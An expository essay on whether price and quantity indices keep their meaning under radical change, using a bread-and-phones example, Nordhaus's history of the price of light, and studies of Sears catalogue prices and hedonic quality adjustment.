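# Do measures of wealth and happiness keep their meaning when the world changes radically? Lessons from price indices and quality adjustment

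## How many prices and quantities become one number

An index number summarises the change in many things as a single figure. Price indices do this for prices, and quantity indices do it for amounts of goods. The best-known quantity index is real GDP, an economy's output with price changes removed. Economists use such figures to compare living standards between two years or two countries. The comparison is fairly safe when people with similar incomes in both situations buy much the same goods at much the same relative prices. It is harder to compare 1800 with today, or today with an economy whose main products nobody has invented yet. A measure can stop being informative once the conditions it was designed for have gone, even though the published number looks no different. How far measures of wealth and happiness survive radical change therefore depends on what each of them assumes.

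Comparing amounts of money isn't enough to tell who is richer, because a doubled income buys nothing extra if every price has doubled too. If all prices changed by the same factor, we could divide income by that factor. But prices never all change together, and there is no natural way to add loaves to telephones. "Real" wealth therefore always depends on a rule for weighing one good against another.

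### Two baskets and two sets of prices

Suppose an economy makes only bread and phones.

| | Loaves | Price of a loaf | Phones | Price of a phone | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Year 1 | 100 | 2 | 20 | 10 | 400 |

Spending has doubled. Bread output has stayed where it was and phone output has risen twentyfold. To say how much total output has grown, one can value both baskets at the same prices and take the ratio. Valuing them at the earlier year's prices gives the Laspeyres index, and valuing them at the later year's prices gives the Paasche index; both names come from German economists of the 1870s. The Fisher index, after the American economist Irving Fisher, is the geometric mean of the two. With p for prices, q for quantities and Σ for a sum over all goods, the formulas, which Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper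 Indexes*, sets out in this form, give:

- Laspeyres: Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀ = 2,100 / 200 = 10.5
- Paasche: Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀ = 400 / 210 ≈ 1.9
- Fisher: √(10.5 × 1.905) ≈ 4.47

Output has therefore grown 10.5-fold, 1.9-fold or 4.47-fold. The results differ only because the phone is weighted differently. The nineteen extra phones add the equivalent of 1,900 loaves at year-0 prices, when a phone is worth 100 loaves, but only 95 at year-1 prices, when it is worth five.

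Price indices instead hold the basket fixed and let prices change. The year-0 basket cost 200 and would now cost 210, so the Laspeyres price index is 1.05, a rise of 5 percent. The year-1 basket costs 400 and would have cost 2,100 in year 0, so the Paasche price index is 0.19, a fall of 81 percent. The Fisher price index is 0.447, and multiplying it by the Fisher quantity index gives 2, matching the doubling of total spending.

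No calculation with these figures settles which answer is right. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, call the Laspeyres and Paasche price indices "equally plausible", and the same is true of their quantity versions, because both use prices that people really paid. Wolfgang Eichhorn proved in 1978 that, for two or more goods, no pair of formulas can calculate a price level from prices alone and a quantity level from quantities alone so that the two always multiply to total spending. The bread and phones show why. If each basket's quantity level did not depend on prices, the ratio between the two baskets would be the same whatever prices one used, but here it is 10.5 with one set of prices and 1.9 with the other.

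Another approach is to list the properties any good index should have and look for a formula with all of them. One such property is time reversal, which means that measuring backwards from year 1 to year 0 should give the reciprocal of the forward result. A plain average of 10.5 and 1.9 fails this test, because it shows output growing 6.2-fold when measured forwards but only 3.2-fold when measured backwards. The Dutch economist Nicolaas Pierson was so upset to find common formulas failing it that in 1896 he proposed giving up index numbers altogether. The geometric mean passes, and Diewert and Shimizu list 21 tests that only the Fisher formula satisfies in full. The Fisher formula fails a further test, circularity, which requires a direct comparison of two years to agree with a comparison that goes through a year in between. That failure matters a good deal when statisticians chain many short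 comparisons together.

Swamy (1965), in *Consistency of Fisher's Tests*, argued that index theory had no consistent set of rules for choosing a formula, and that at least two of the standard rules conflict with economic theory. Even someone who accepts all 21 tests still has to say what there is 4.47 times as much of, which requires a theory of what the goods are for.

### The cost of a fixed standard of living

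In 1924 the Russian economist Alexander Konüs proposed a cost-of-living index that compares the spending a household needs to reach the same level of satisfaction at two sets of prices. If C(u, p) is the smallest sum that buys satisfaction u at prices p, the index is C(u, p₁) / C(u, p₀), where p₀ and p₁ are the prices in the earlier and later years. The index holds satisfaction fixed, so the basket of goods can change between the two years.

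Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, relates the true cost-of-living index to formulas calculated from observed prices and quantities. A household that can afford its old basket at the new prices is no worse off, but it can usually reach the same standard of living for less by buying more of whatever has become relatively cheap. The Laspeyres price index, which uses the old basket, is therefore an upper limit on the true index at the old standard of living. By the same reasoning, the Paasche price index, which uses the new basket, is a lower limit on the true index at the new standard.

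Getting from limits to an exact figure requires some knowledge of tastes. Suppose the bread-and-phones economy has one household, whose satisfaction is the square root of loaves times phones. Such a household always spends half its budget on each good, so it would have chosen exactly the baskets in the table. In year 0 its satisfaction is √(100 × 1) = 10. Repeating that basket in year 1 would cost 210, but about 22 loaves and 4.5 phones give the same satisfaction and cost only 89.4. The cost-of-living index is therefore 89.4/200, or 0.447, which exactly equals the Fisher price index. The best argument for the Fisher formula is Diewert's proof that this match is exact for a whole family of tastes, including this one, and that nobody needs to estimate the tastes first.

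The household's tastes are homothetic, which means that doubling every quantity in a basket doubles the satisfaction, and in general f(λq) = λf(q). Budget shares then depend on relative prices and not on how rich the household is. Reaching twice the satisfaction costs twice as much, so C(u, p) equals u times the cost of a single unit, c(p). In the cost-of-living index, u cancels and leaves c(p₁) / c(p₀), which is the same for rich and poor. Dividing the ratio of new spending to old by this index gives f(q₁) / f(q₀), a quantity index that is a ratio of satisfactions. For the household in the example, it is 44.7/10, or 4.47.

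The 4.47 means that the household is exactly as content with its year-1 basket as it would be with 4.47 copies of its year-0 basket, or 447 loaves and 4.47 phones. It does not follow that the household is 4.47 times as happy, because the satisfaction function only ranks baskets, as Trammell (2026) points out in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*.

*Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (Samuelson and Swamy, 1974) gives the classic account of this result, which holds for a whole economy if everyone has the same unchanging homothetic tastes and faces the same prices. The result doesn't contradict Eichhorn's impossibility proof, which covers every conceivable pairing of prices with quantities. Samuelson and Swamy consider only the quantities that households choose at the prices they face, and the single index exists because those choices link quantities to prices.

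It is as important that people share the same tastes as that those tastes are homothetic. The economist Arthur Pigou conjectured that a rise in real national income always indicates a gain in welfare, provided the same people keep the same tastes and the same relative shares of income. Moore and Chipman (1980) found that when each person's tastes are homothetic, the conjecture holds if and only if those tastes are also identical from person to person. This is true even if a gain in welfare means only that the winners could compensate the losers.

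### Why real budgets break the condition

Oddly, the square-root household would be just as well off if it gave up 78 of its 100 loaves for three and a half more phones. Another household might need 100 loaves a year, have no use for more, and spend whatever remains on phones. It would also have bought exactly the two baskets in the table. Its year-0 standard of living cost 200 in year 0 and 210 in year 1, a rise of 5 percent. Its year-1 standard of living would have cost 2,100 in year 0 but cost 400 in year 1, a fall of 81 percent. Both figures are true cost-of-living indices for the same household over the same period, and the table doesn't show which of the two households bought the baskets.

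Real households partly resemble the bread-needing household. In 1857 the statistician Ernst Engel found that households spend a smaller share of their budgets on food as they grow richer, and economists have confirmed it ever since. In 1957 Hendrik Houthakker checked some 40 surveys from about 30 countries, and Engel's law held in all of them. *How to Measure Living Standards and Productivity* (Oulton 2009) shows how this affects a price index. The working-class families Engel studied spent 60 percent of their budgets on food. If food prices rose by 20 percent, such a family would need close to 12 percent more money to live as before, since it has little else to cut. A modern British household that spends 15 percent of its budget on food at home would need 3 percent more at most. The same price change therefore raises the cost of living by different amounts, depending on whose standard of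 living is held fixed. Oulton adds that when budget shares vary with income in this way, which economists call non-homothetic tastes, the true index can even fall outside the range between the Paasche and Laspeyres indices.

Within a single wealthy country, the spending patterns of rich and poor depart less from homothetic tastes than people often suppose. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises*, the poorest fifth of American households spent 33.0 percent of their before-tax income on food in 2024, and the richest fifth spent 6.4 percent. But the poorest fifth spends about twice its before-tax income, so shares of income exaggerate the contrast. Dividing the same food bills by the total spending that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) reports for each group gives shares of about 16 and 11 percent. The drop from 60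 to 15 percent over a century and a half is much larger than that gap. Oulton also mentions a study of 17 developed countries whose buying patterns did fit homothetic tastes. He suspects this was partly because the countries had similar incomes and partly because the test was weak. If he is right, assuming homothetic tastes does little harm when incomes are similar and more as they diverge.

*Measuring growth in consumer welfare with income-dependent preferences* (Jaravel and Lashkari, 2024) corrects American consumption figures for the way tastes vary with income. With 2019 prices as the reference, the uncorrected measure understates average household consumption in 1955 by 11.5 percent and so overstates growth since then by 0.18 percentage points a year. This error is noticeable but not ruinous over 64 years in which American households became much richer.

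The case for the ordinary statistics is even stronger over very short steps. In *Is the output growth rate in NIPA a welfare measure?*, Durán and Licandro (2022) study model economies whose households may differ in tastes, wealth and income. They hold today's prices and preferences fixed and ask how much extra income today would be worth as much as the change about to happen. From one moment to the next, that amount matches the growth rate that national accountants calculate. The result depends on weighting each household in proportion to its income. It also covers only small changes, which leaves open what one gets by chaining thousands of them together.

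Konüs proved that the true cost-of-living index for some standard of living between the old and the new always lies between the Paasche and Laspeyres indices. Diewert concluded that if the two are not too far apart, their geometric mean should be a good approximation to a true index. They are close for most pairs of neighbouring years. For the bread and phones, however, one index falls by 81 percent and the other rises by 5 percent, so it is little use knowing that the true index for some unspecified intermediate standard lies between them. The gap between the two is therefore a rough gauge of how unreliable a comparison is, and anyone with the prices and quantities for both periods can compute it.

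Statistical offices could in principle estimate people's tastes directly and calculate the Konüs index from them. Using a standard model of demand, Oulton calculated that doing this for the roughly 650 items in the British consumer price index would take more than three centuries of annual data. He proposes estimating only how purchases respond to income, which needs far less data. For now, the offices use formulas. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) quotes a commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics who called the cost-of-living index "a theoretical construct" and not a single formula ready for practical use.

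### Reading the world and steering it

So far, an observer has used the index only to compare two existing situations, where people have already made their choices, and judge in which one people are better off. A government, a company or a machine can also use the index as a target, choosing whichever achievable outcome makes it largest. Success at comparing existing situations is weak evidence that an index is a good target.

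Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues that real GDP's success in tracking prosperity does not show that, among the possible futures of one economy, the one with faster GDP growth is better. He grants that GDP tracks prosperity well between countries at one time, between nearby years in one country, and between distant decades in one country. Someone about to be dropped into a random country should nearly always hope for one with high GDP. But these correlations come from histories that actually happened, while choosing between technologies means comparing possible futures, most of which will never happen.

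The bread and phones example shows how an index can work as a measure but fail as a target. Suppose a planner in year 1 is told to raise output valued at year-0 prices, which stands at 2,100. Closing every bakery and making 22 phones instead of 20 raises it to 2,200. Measured output rises by almost 5 percent, but people have nothing to eat. This is a small example of proxy failure, in which maximising a stand-in for something valuable ends up reducing the valuable thing. Someone who only uses the index to measure a market economy is unlikely to see such a basket, because hungry households would bid up the price of bread long before it ran out, giving bakers a reason to keep baking. Year-0 prices were a fair guide to what people wanted only near the quantities people chose at the time, and the planner has no reason to stay near those quantities.

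## The price of light, and what happens when a correction is carried back for centuries

The bread-and-phones economy sold the same two goods in both years, but over two centuries much of what people buy is replaced. American households lit their rooms with candles in 1800, and by 1992 they used electric lamps, which nobody in 1800 could have bought at any price.

Statistical offices usually follow each product while it is on sale and join the separate price series end to end. When a new item replaces an old one in the American consumer price index (CPI), staff price both in the same month and attribute the whole price difference to quality, as Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) explain in their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*. Suppose oil lamps provide an evening's light for 100 pence, and electric bulbs then arrive and provide the same light for 20 pence. If neither product's price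 changes while it is on sale, the joined index stays flat even though light has become 80 percent cheaper.

### Pricing light instead of lamps

*Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1994) avoids having to link the prices of different lighting devices by pricing the light itself. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, chose lighting because the service has stayed the same while the devices that provide it have changed completely. His unit is the lumen-hour. A lumen measures how much visible light a source gives off. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, and a traditional 60-watt bulb 860. A thousand lumen-hours is about 70 minutes of light from that bulb, or 77 hours from one candle.

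To compare light sources from different eras, he needed to know how much light each one produced from its fuel, and he measured some of the oldest himself. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the light with a meter. He then fitted a Roman lamp with a wick and filled it with sesame oil. An eggcupful burned all day, more brightly than the wood. Dividing the price of a fuel by the light it produces gives the price of light, and dividing that by the hourly wage gives the hours of work needed to buy it.

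Human Progress, a website about long-run trends in living standards, lists many of Nordhaus's figures. An open fire gives 0.00235 lumens per watt and a sesame-oil lamp about 0.06. An electric bulb of 1883 gave 2.6, and a compact fluorescent lamp of 1992 about 68. In the Paleolithic, 1,000 lumen-hours of light took 58 hours of work, most of it spent gathering wood. The same amount took 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900, and about 0.4 seconds in 1992.

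Part of that fall comes from higher wages, but light also became far cheaper in money terms. Bresnahan and Gordon put its 1992 price at one three-hundredth of the 1800 level. Nordhaus found that a traditional index of light prices overstates price growth since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Together, these figures imply that the traditional index rose three- to fivefold while the true price fell by more than 99 percent. The error averages between 3.5 and 4 percent a year over 192 years.

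Light is an unusually easy case because the service has a fixed physical unit, the lumen-hour, which was the same in Babylon as in Boston. Most services have no such unit. The BBC gives the example of travelling from Lisbon to Luanda, which once took months under sail, then days by steamship, and now takes hours by plane. Nobody can say how many flights one voyage is worth without knowing what travellers would pay for speed and comfort.

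Pricing light by the lumen is still imperfect. A fire also warms people and cooks their dinner, so charging all the wood to light makes prehistoric light look too expensive. Tallow candles smoked and stank, and counting lumens leaves out the benefit of cleaner light. Neither problem matters much next to a 45,000-fold fall in the labour cost of light since 1800.

Measuring how much better off cheap light has made people is harder. Five 60-watt bulbs burning for three hours every evening give about 4.7 million lumen-hours a year. Buying that much light takes 34 minutes of work at the 1992 rate, but would have taken some 25,000 hours, or roughly ten years of work, at the 1800 rate, so no ordinary household in 1800 used anything like that much. If a household spent, say, 2 percent of its income on candles, free light would have let it live as before on 2 percent less income. Bresnahan and Gordon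 add that people put each extra lumen to less valuable uses as light gets cheaper, and that their great-grandparents would probably have thought most of those uses wasteful. The gain therefore looks modest when it is based on the amount of light a household used in 1800, and enormous when it is based on the amount a modern household uses.

### From one service to two centuries of wages

Nordhaus suspected that the official figures had missed improvements in many other goods. He sorted purchases into three groups, from those that had barely changed, such as food eaten at home, to those that technology had transformed, such as transport and medical care. He then guessed how much faster the official price index for each group rises each year than a true one would. For all purchases, his low estimate of this bias was 0.5 percentage points a year and his high estimate was 1.4. Bresnahan and Gordon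 describe this step as more speculative than the work on light.

According to the official data, American real wages rose 13- to 18-fold between 1800 and 1992. Correcting for an annual bias of b over those 192 years multiplies that growth by e^(192b), which is 2.6 for the low estimate of the bias and 14.7 for the high one. Nordhaus calculated a 40-fold rise with the low estimate and a 190-fold rise with the high one. The 40 lies between 13 × 2.6 (about 34) and 18 × 2.6 (about 47), and the 190 is close to 13 × 14.7 (about 191).

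Charles Hulten, the economist who commented on the paper at its conference, used each growth factor to work back from American disposable income per head in 1991, about $17,200, to its level in 1800. The official factor gives $1,300 a year in 1991 dollars, the low-bias factor $430 and the high-bias factor $90.

Robert Gordon, one of the two editors of that conference volume, illustrates the problem with potatoes in *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox*. He starts from the 1992 median American household income of $30,786 and a white potato price of 31 cents a pound. He adds the high bias of 1.4 percent a year to official wage growth, also 1.4 percent a year, which implies that income grew 216-fold from 1800 to 1992. The median household of 1800 would then have lived on about $142 a year in 1992 dollars, enough for 1.3 pounds of potatoes a day and nothing else.

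He then carried the bias back to 1569, the year the painter Pieter Bruegel the Elder died. He assumed that official wage figures would have shown no growth between 1569 and 1800, had they existed. His printed figures are slightly inconsistent. He gives a growth factor of 5,482 and an income of $5.59, but $30,786 divided by 5,482 is $5.62. Without intermediate rounding, the factor is 5,486 and the income is $5.61. With any of these incomes, the household could afford 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day. Yet Gordon remarks that the townspeople in Bruegel's paintings often look overfed.

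Repeating his calculation with the low bias, and with none, gives the following incomes in 1992 dollars:

| Assumed bias per year | Household income, 1800 | Potatoes per day, 1800 | Household income, 1569 | Potatoes per day, 1569 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,094 | 18.5 lb | $2,094 | 18.5 lb |
| 0.5 points | $802 | 7.1 lb | $253 | 2.2 lb |
| 1.4 points | $142 | 1.3 lb | $5.61 | 0.8 oz |

A pound of potatoes contains roughly 350 kilocalories, so 18.5 pounds would feed about three adults. Under the low estimate, a whole household in 1569 would have had less than half the calories one adult needs. Potatoes aren't the cheapest source of calories, so this test is rough, but no choice of food would make the bottom row plausible.

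### A bias that changes with the era

The arithmetic is sound, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, most likely the constant rate. Rates vary widely in Nordhaus's own series on light, where the labour cost fell by about 3 percent a year in the nineteenth century and about 8 percent a year in the twentieth. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) quotes his figures for earlier periods, in which the light a 75-watt bulb gives in an hour took 41 hours of work in Babylon and about five at the time of the American Revolution. That is a fall of less than 0.1 percent a year. Nordhaus told Kestenbaum and Goldstein of the American broadcaster NPR that the improvements before about 1800 were "very modest".

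The calculation also applies the same correction to every household's budget. The largest improvements came in areas such as transport, home entertainment and medicine, but poor households in 1800 spent most of their money on food, which had changed least. Finding the 1992 income that would match their standard of living would require weighting the bias by what people that poor buy. Bresnahan and Gordon therefore want long-run comparisons to start from the tastes of people at the beginning of the period as well as at the end.

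Gordon goes further and argues that the official index must at some point have understated inflation for several major kinds of spending. The potatoes alone don't prove this. If the bias had been 1.4 points a year since 1940 and zero before, the implied income of 1800 would only halve, and carrying the correction back to 1569 would not reduce implied income any further. Finding out whether the bias was ever negative requires looking at the records of particular periods.

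Costa (2000), in *American Living Standards, 1888-1994*, used Engel's law, that the share of spending on food falls as income rises, to check the official income figures. If that share falls faster than official real income would predict, after allowing for family size and the relative price of food, the official price index has probably overstated inflation. Between 1919 and 1935, food fell from 34 to 26 percent of American spending, although official real income per head was lower in 1935 than in 1919. Costa concluded that real income had grown by 0.5 percent a year.

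Costa put the bias at −0.1 percentage points a year between 1888 and 1919, 0.7 between 1919 and 1935, and 0.3 in the 1960s. It then jumped to 2.7 between 1973 and 1982 and fell to 0.6 between 1983 and 1994. No single rate fits the whole period. One weakness of the method is that anything else that changes how much people at a given income spend on food will look like an error in the price index. Costa notes that households once bought whole, feathered chickens and later bought boned and skinned breasts. She decided she could not combine the 1935 survey with the later ones.

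### Rents that rose faster than the official index

Housing is a clearer case of an official index that rose too slowly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American rents rose 10.7-fold between 1914 and 2006, or 2.6 percent a year, while overall prices rose 3.3 percent a year. By these figures, rent became much cheaper relative to other things. In *Rental Prices and the Cost of Living in the United States, 1914–2006*, Lyons, Shertzer and Gray (2026) estimate that housing costs rose 28.4-fold, with rents growing about 3.7 percent a year.

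The gap arose in good part because the Bureau's survey captured too few changes of tenant. Landlords often leave the rent alone while a tenant stays and raise it to the market rate when the tenant moves out, so the survey missed many of the increases. The problem grew worse in 1942, when the Bureau stopped collecting rents from the files of agents and owners and began surveying tenants by post. The Bureau fixed the survey between 1978 and 1985 but never revised the earlier figures.

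Lyons and colleagues used just over a million newspaper advertisements from 30 cities. They compared rents between each pair of consecutive years, adjusting for each home's size, type and location. Advertisements show what new tenants pay, which can change sooner than the average tenant's rent, but over 92 years the two should rise by similar amounts.

Improvements that the advertisements don't mention, such as better heating or wiring, are a bigger worry. Comparing neighbouring years keeps each error small, but the errors could add up over 92 years. Unrecorded improvement of 1 percent a year would account for most of the gap between 2.6 and 3.7 percent. Lyons and colleagues checked the advertised homes against census data and found no drift towards higher-quality homes, but that check relied on characteristics such as the number of bedrooms and dwelling type. The best reason to believe their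 correction goes in the right direction is that the known fault in the Bureau's survey would have caused the kind of error they corrected.

With the new housing figures, overall inflation from 1914 to 2006 averages 3.6 percent a year instead of 3.3. Compounded over the whole period, the difference between these rounded rates makes the total rise in prices about 30 percent larger and the growth factor for real incomes nearly a quarter smaller.

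This correction runs in the opposite direction to Nordhaus's, as does the one Gordon proposes for postwar clothing prices. An index can contain both kinds of error at once, and the American CPI of the 1970s probably did. Costa found that it overstated inflation most in 1973–82, while Lyons and colleagues found that it seriously understated the rise in rents between 1965 and 1980. Both can be right only if the index overstated the rise in other prices by even more than Costa's overall estimate suggests.

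## Sears catalogues: one archive, two verdicts on quality

The official price index for rent rose too slowly, and Gordon suspected the same of clothing. He checked this against the general catalogue of Sears, Roebuck, in which the American mail-order retailer printed prices, pictures and descriptions of its goods until 1993. In the 1914 catalogue, a cotton house dress with braid and ruffles cost 98 cents, and a man's all-wool suit cost $4.50. From 1914 to 1993, the official clothing index rose 7.6-fold, while the price of the median Sears dress rose 32.7-fold.

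Dresses might have become four times as good, Sears might have become more expensive relative to other shops, or the official index might have missed most of the price increase. Gordon concluded that the index was mostly at fault. In 2026 two economists at MIT also studied Sears catalogues and concluded that the official indices had risen far too fast, because they had not fully accounted for how much goods had improved.

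### Two ways to hold quality constant

Suppose a catalogue lists these dresses in two successive years:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dress A | $10 | $10 |
| Plain dress B | $10 | not on sale |
| Plain dress C | not on sale | $14.40 |
| Silk dress D | $20 | not on sale |
| Silk dress E | not on sale | $24 |
| Silk dress F | not on sale | $24 |

The average price rises from $13.33 to $18.10, or 36 percent, but part of that is because silk dresses have gone from a third of the total to half. A matched-model index compares only items on sale in both years. Dress A is the only such item, and its price hasn't changed, so the index shows no inflation. Matching holds quality constant, but it misses any price increase that a shop makes by replacing one model with another.

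A hedonic index uses all the dresses. It holds quality constant by estimating what each characteristic is worth, usually with a regression on the logarithm of price:

ln(price) = a + b × silk + d × year + error

Here "silk" is 1 for a silk dress and 0 for a plain one, and "year" is 1 in year 1 and 0 in year 0. The best-fitting values are b = 0.69 and d = 0.18. Since e^0.69 is about 2, silk doubles the price of a dress. Since e^0.18 is about 1.2, a dress of given fabric costs 20 percent more than it did a year earlier. The average price rose 36 percent, and dividing 1.36 by 1.2 gives 1.13, a 13 percent gain in average quality, all from the extra silk. If dress C is also better sewn than A, and nobody recorded the stitching, the 20 percent estimate is too high.

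Economists call this the time-dummy version, and it assumes that the premium for silk is the same in both years. The imputation version runs a separate regression for each year and uses it to estimate what each dress would have cost in the year it wasn't on sale. With these figures the two versions agree. But suppose silk dresses cost only $18 in year 1. The estimated price of a plain dress then rises by 20 percent, from $10 to $12, while the estimated price of a silk dress falls by 10 percent, from $20 to $18. The three dresses of year 0 would cost 5 percent more in year 1, but the four dresses of year 1 would have cost the same in year 0. The result depends on which year's mix of characteristics is priced, just as the Laspeyres and Paasche indices differ because they price different years' mixes of goods.

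### What hedonic prices mean

Sherwin Rosen's *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (1974) explains what the coefficient on silk measures in a competitive market. Each buyer moves up the range until a little more quality costs as much as it is worth to her. Each maker raises quality until a little more would add as much to costs as to the price. The slope of the price schedule therefore equals the value of extra quality to buyers at that point and its cost to sellers there. It doesn't measure the value to anyone else. A woman who chose a plain dress presumably values silk at less than the $10 premium, and one who chose silk might have paid $30 more for it.

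Ariel Pakes showed in 2003 how much of this is lost when firms have some power over prices. The schedule then mixes costs, tastes and profit margins, and a coefficient need not even have the expected sign. But the schedule still gives an upper limit on the rise in the cost of living. If the woman bought silk dress D for $20, and the year-1 regression prices a dress with its characteristics at $24, another $4 would let her buy its equivalent and be no worse off. She might do better by buying something else, so $4 is the most she needs in compensation, an upper limit like the Laspeyres index.

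The argument fails if the regression leaves out something she cared about, or if nothing like dress D is still on sale. Even when the argument holds, it gives only a limit, because she might gain a great deal from a kind of dress that didn't exist in year 0, and the estimated price of her old one wouldn't reflect that gain.

### Gordon's dresses

Gordon built matched-model indices for most types of clothing, using about 10,000 exact comparisons. He had enough data for a hedonic index only for women's dresses. From the descriptions and photographs, his assistants coded some 6,500 observations for weight and ten yes-or-no features, such as lace or embroidery, a belt, a jacket, a zipper, and whether the fabric was high-grade, such as silk or wool. He ran a time-dummy regression on each pair of neighbouring years with usable data and chained the results. On average, a dress that weighed 10 percent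 more cost about 7 percent more.

The growth rates below combine his figures for shorter periods where necessary.

| Women's dresses, percent a year | 1914–47 | 1947–88 | 1914–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sears matched-model index | 1.8 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Official index | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Sears hedonic index | 2.1 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Average Sears price | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

Over 74 years, the matched-model index rose 1.7-fold and the hedonic index about 15-fold, although both come from the same catalogues. Taken literally, the matched-model index implies that a dress of a given quality cost no more in 1988 than in 1947.

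The pair of years that Gordon checked himself shows how that happened. Between 1978 and 1979, the hedonic index rose 31 percent and the matched-model index less than 5 percent. The matched-model figure came from a single polyester-cotton dress in two size ranges, whose standard version rose from $11.44 to $11.99. Most other dresses had changed too much to match. A cap-sleeve dress that looked the same in both photographs had lost its collar and one of its two pockets and gained four ounces, while its price rose from $18 to $25. A two-piece dress lost a third of its weight, but its price still rose from $20 to $24.

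Gordon's explanation is that clothing firms raise prices when they change styles, so matching misses the increases. Computer makers tend to cut prices when they bring out new models, and matching misses the cuts. Something similar can happen in microprocessors. *The Price of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on AI services, cites a 2018 study that priced chips by their benchmark scores.<br>

*The Price of Intelligence* summarises the result as showing that the official matched-model index understated the fall in chip prices once the posted prices of existing chips stopped changing.

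Gordon measures quality by dividing the average dress price by the hedonic index. This measure falls by 0.6 percent a year up to 1947 and is at about its 1947 level in 1988, a total loss of some 17 percent. Gordon calls the change negligible and suggests that historians could treat raw clothing prices as a fair guide to inflation for most of the century.

That conclusion is uncertain because the price series behind it, which he labels a median, moves in step with the average price in his sample. The average rose about 12-fold from 1914 to 1988, while the median rose 32.7-fold from 1914 to 1993. The median rose more because a few expensive dresses pulled up the average in the 1914 catalogue. If median and average prices rose equally after 1988, the median dress cost about 25 times as much in 1988 as in 1914. Against a 15-fold rise in the hedonic index, that would be a quality gain of roughly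 70 percent.

Some of the coefficients are also hard to interpret as quality. For most of the 1950s, a dress labelled as needing dry cleaning cost around 40 percent more than one that wasn't, other things equal. The label probably stood in for better cloth or construction that the other features missed, since buyers wouldn't pay extra for the trouble of dry cleaning. Two-thirds of the dresses had the label in 1950 and none did in 1980, so the regressions treat the arrival of washable dresses as a loss of quality. Gordon suspects that Sears may just have stopped printing the information.

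He doesn't apply the dress figures directly to all clothing. Sears began as a discounter and moved towards the middle of the market, so its prices probably rose faster than those of other shops, and men's clothes change style less often. His final estimate is that the official index understated clothing inflation by 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year from 1947 to 1988. He finds no evidence that it did so before 1947.

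### Five million listings

The MIT study, by Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Benjamin Wittenbrink, covers consumer goods of all kinds. It uses 5.1 million Sears listings from 1900 to 1990, according to the abstract in *Cataloging Growth*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Language models extracted the product information and turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The embeddings replaced Gordon's weights, belts and zippers in the hedonic regressions.

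American consumption of goods grew 10.3-fold between 1900 and 1990 when measured with standard price indices, and 39-fold with the new index. Judging by the size of the conventional figure, these seem to be national totals. If so, population growth accounts for a factor of about 3.3, and consumption per person rose threefold by the standard indices and 12-fold by the new one. The difference between the two indices averages 1.5 percentage points a year, close to Nordhaus's high guess for the bias across all purchases. The difference is largest before the Second World War.

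Embeddings can predict prices. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (2023) describes models built with Amazon's clothing data.

 

The neural networks in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* used descriptions and images to explain 80 to 90 percent of the variation in the prices of clothes outside the training data. Gordon's eleven characteristics explained between about half and four-fifths in most years. But a model can predict prices well without measuring quality. If expensive goods have more enthusiastic descriptions, and Sears's copywriters grew more enthusiastic about everything, a text-based index would show quality rising even if only the descriptions had changed.

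### Where the two studies disagree

Coverage could account for much of the gap. Gordon says that durable goods improve steadily, while dresses mostly change without improving. Suppose clothing made up a fifth of spending on goods, and official indices understated clothing inflation by 1.5 points a year throughout. The official indices for everything else would then have to overstate inflation by about 2.2 points a year to produce the MIT result. That is a large error, but not an absurd one for a century in which refrigerators, radios and washing machines were introduced.

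The two studies also conflict less before the war than their main findings suggest. Up to 1947, Gordon's hedonic index for dresses rose 0.65 points a year more slowly than the official one, so the official index seems to have overstated inflation in his comparison too. Household-budget evidence for the 1920s and 1930s (Costa 2001) agrees with this.

Sears's drift away from discounting can't explain the disagreement, because it would make both catalogue-based indices rise too fast. Correcting for it would move Gordon's postwar results closer to the official index and the MIT results further from it.

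The evidence on dresses themselves is harder to reconcile. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) repeats an example from the MIT paper. $5.98 bought a plaid gingham dress in 1922, a more intricate silk and wool dress in 1925, and an ornate all-silk dress in 1928. In Gordon's regressions for the late 1920s, a high-grade fabric such as silk multiplied the price of a dress by about 2.6. By that estimate, getting silk for the price of gingham means the quality-adjusted price fell by more than 60 percent. Yet Gordon's yearly coefficients add up to a fall of only 3 percent between 1922 and 1928.

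Three dresses chosen as an illustration aren't an index, and the choice of dates affects the comparison. The share of dresses in high-grade fabrics in Gordon's sample rose from 18 percent in 1921 to 47 percent in 1926, then fell below 1 percent by 1936. A comparison that stops in 1928 includes the silk dresses but not their later disappearance. It is still unclear whether the embeddings reflect real improvements that Gordon's list left out or changes in how Sears wrote about dresses. Running the text-based method on his dresses alone, year by year, would help to separate the two.

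### Inferring prices from what people buy

Another approach uses market shares instead of product descriptions. *Inferring Prices from Quantities* (Argente, Hsieh and Lee, 2026) starts with Greek yogurt, which improved between 2007 and 2017, although the price per ounce did not reflect this. The improvement showed up in sales, as ordinary yogurt's share of the market fell by almost 50 percentage points. If ordinary yogurt's price is reliable, its loss of market share indicates how much the quality-adjusted price of yogurt as a whole has fallen.

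Their formula is

change in ln(share) = −(σ − 1) × change in ln(p/P)

where p is the price of the reliably measured goods, P is the overall price level, and σ measures how readily people switch between goods. They estimate σ at 2.91 for broad categories of American spending. If the reliable goods rise in price by 2 percent and lose 1.91 percent of their share, overall inflation is therefore 1 percent.

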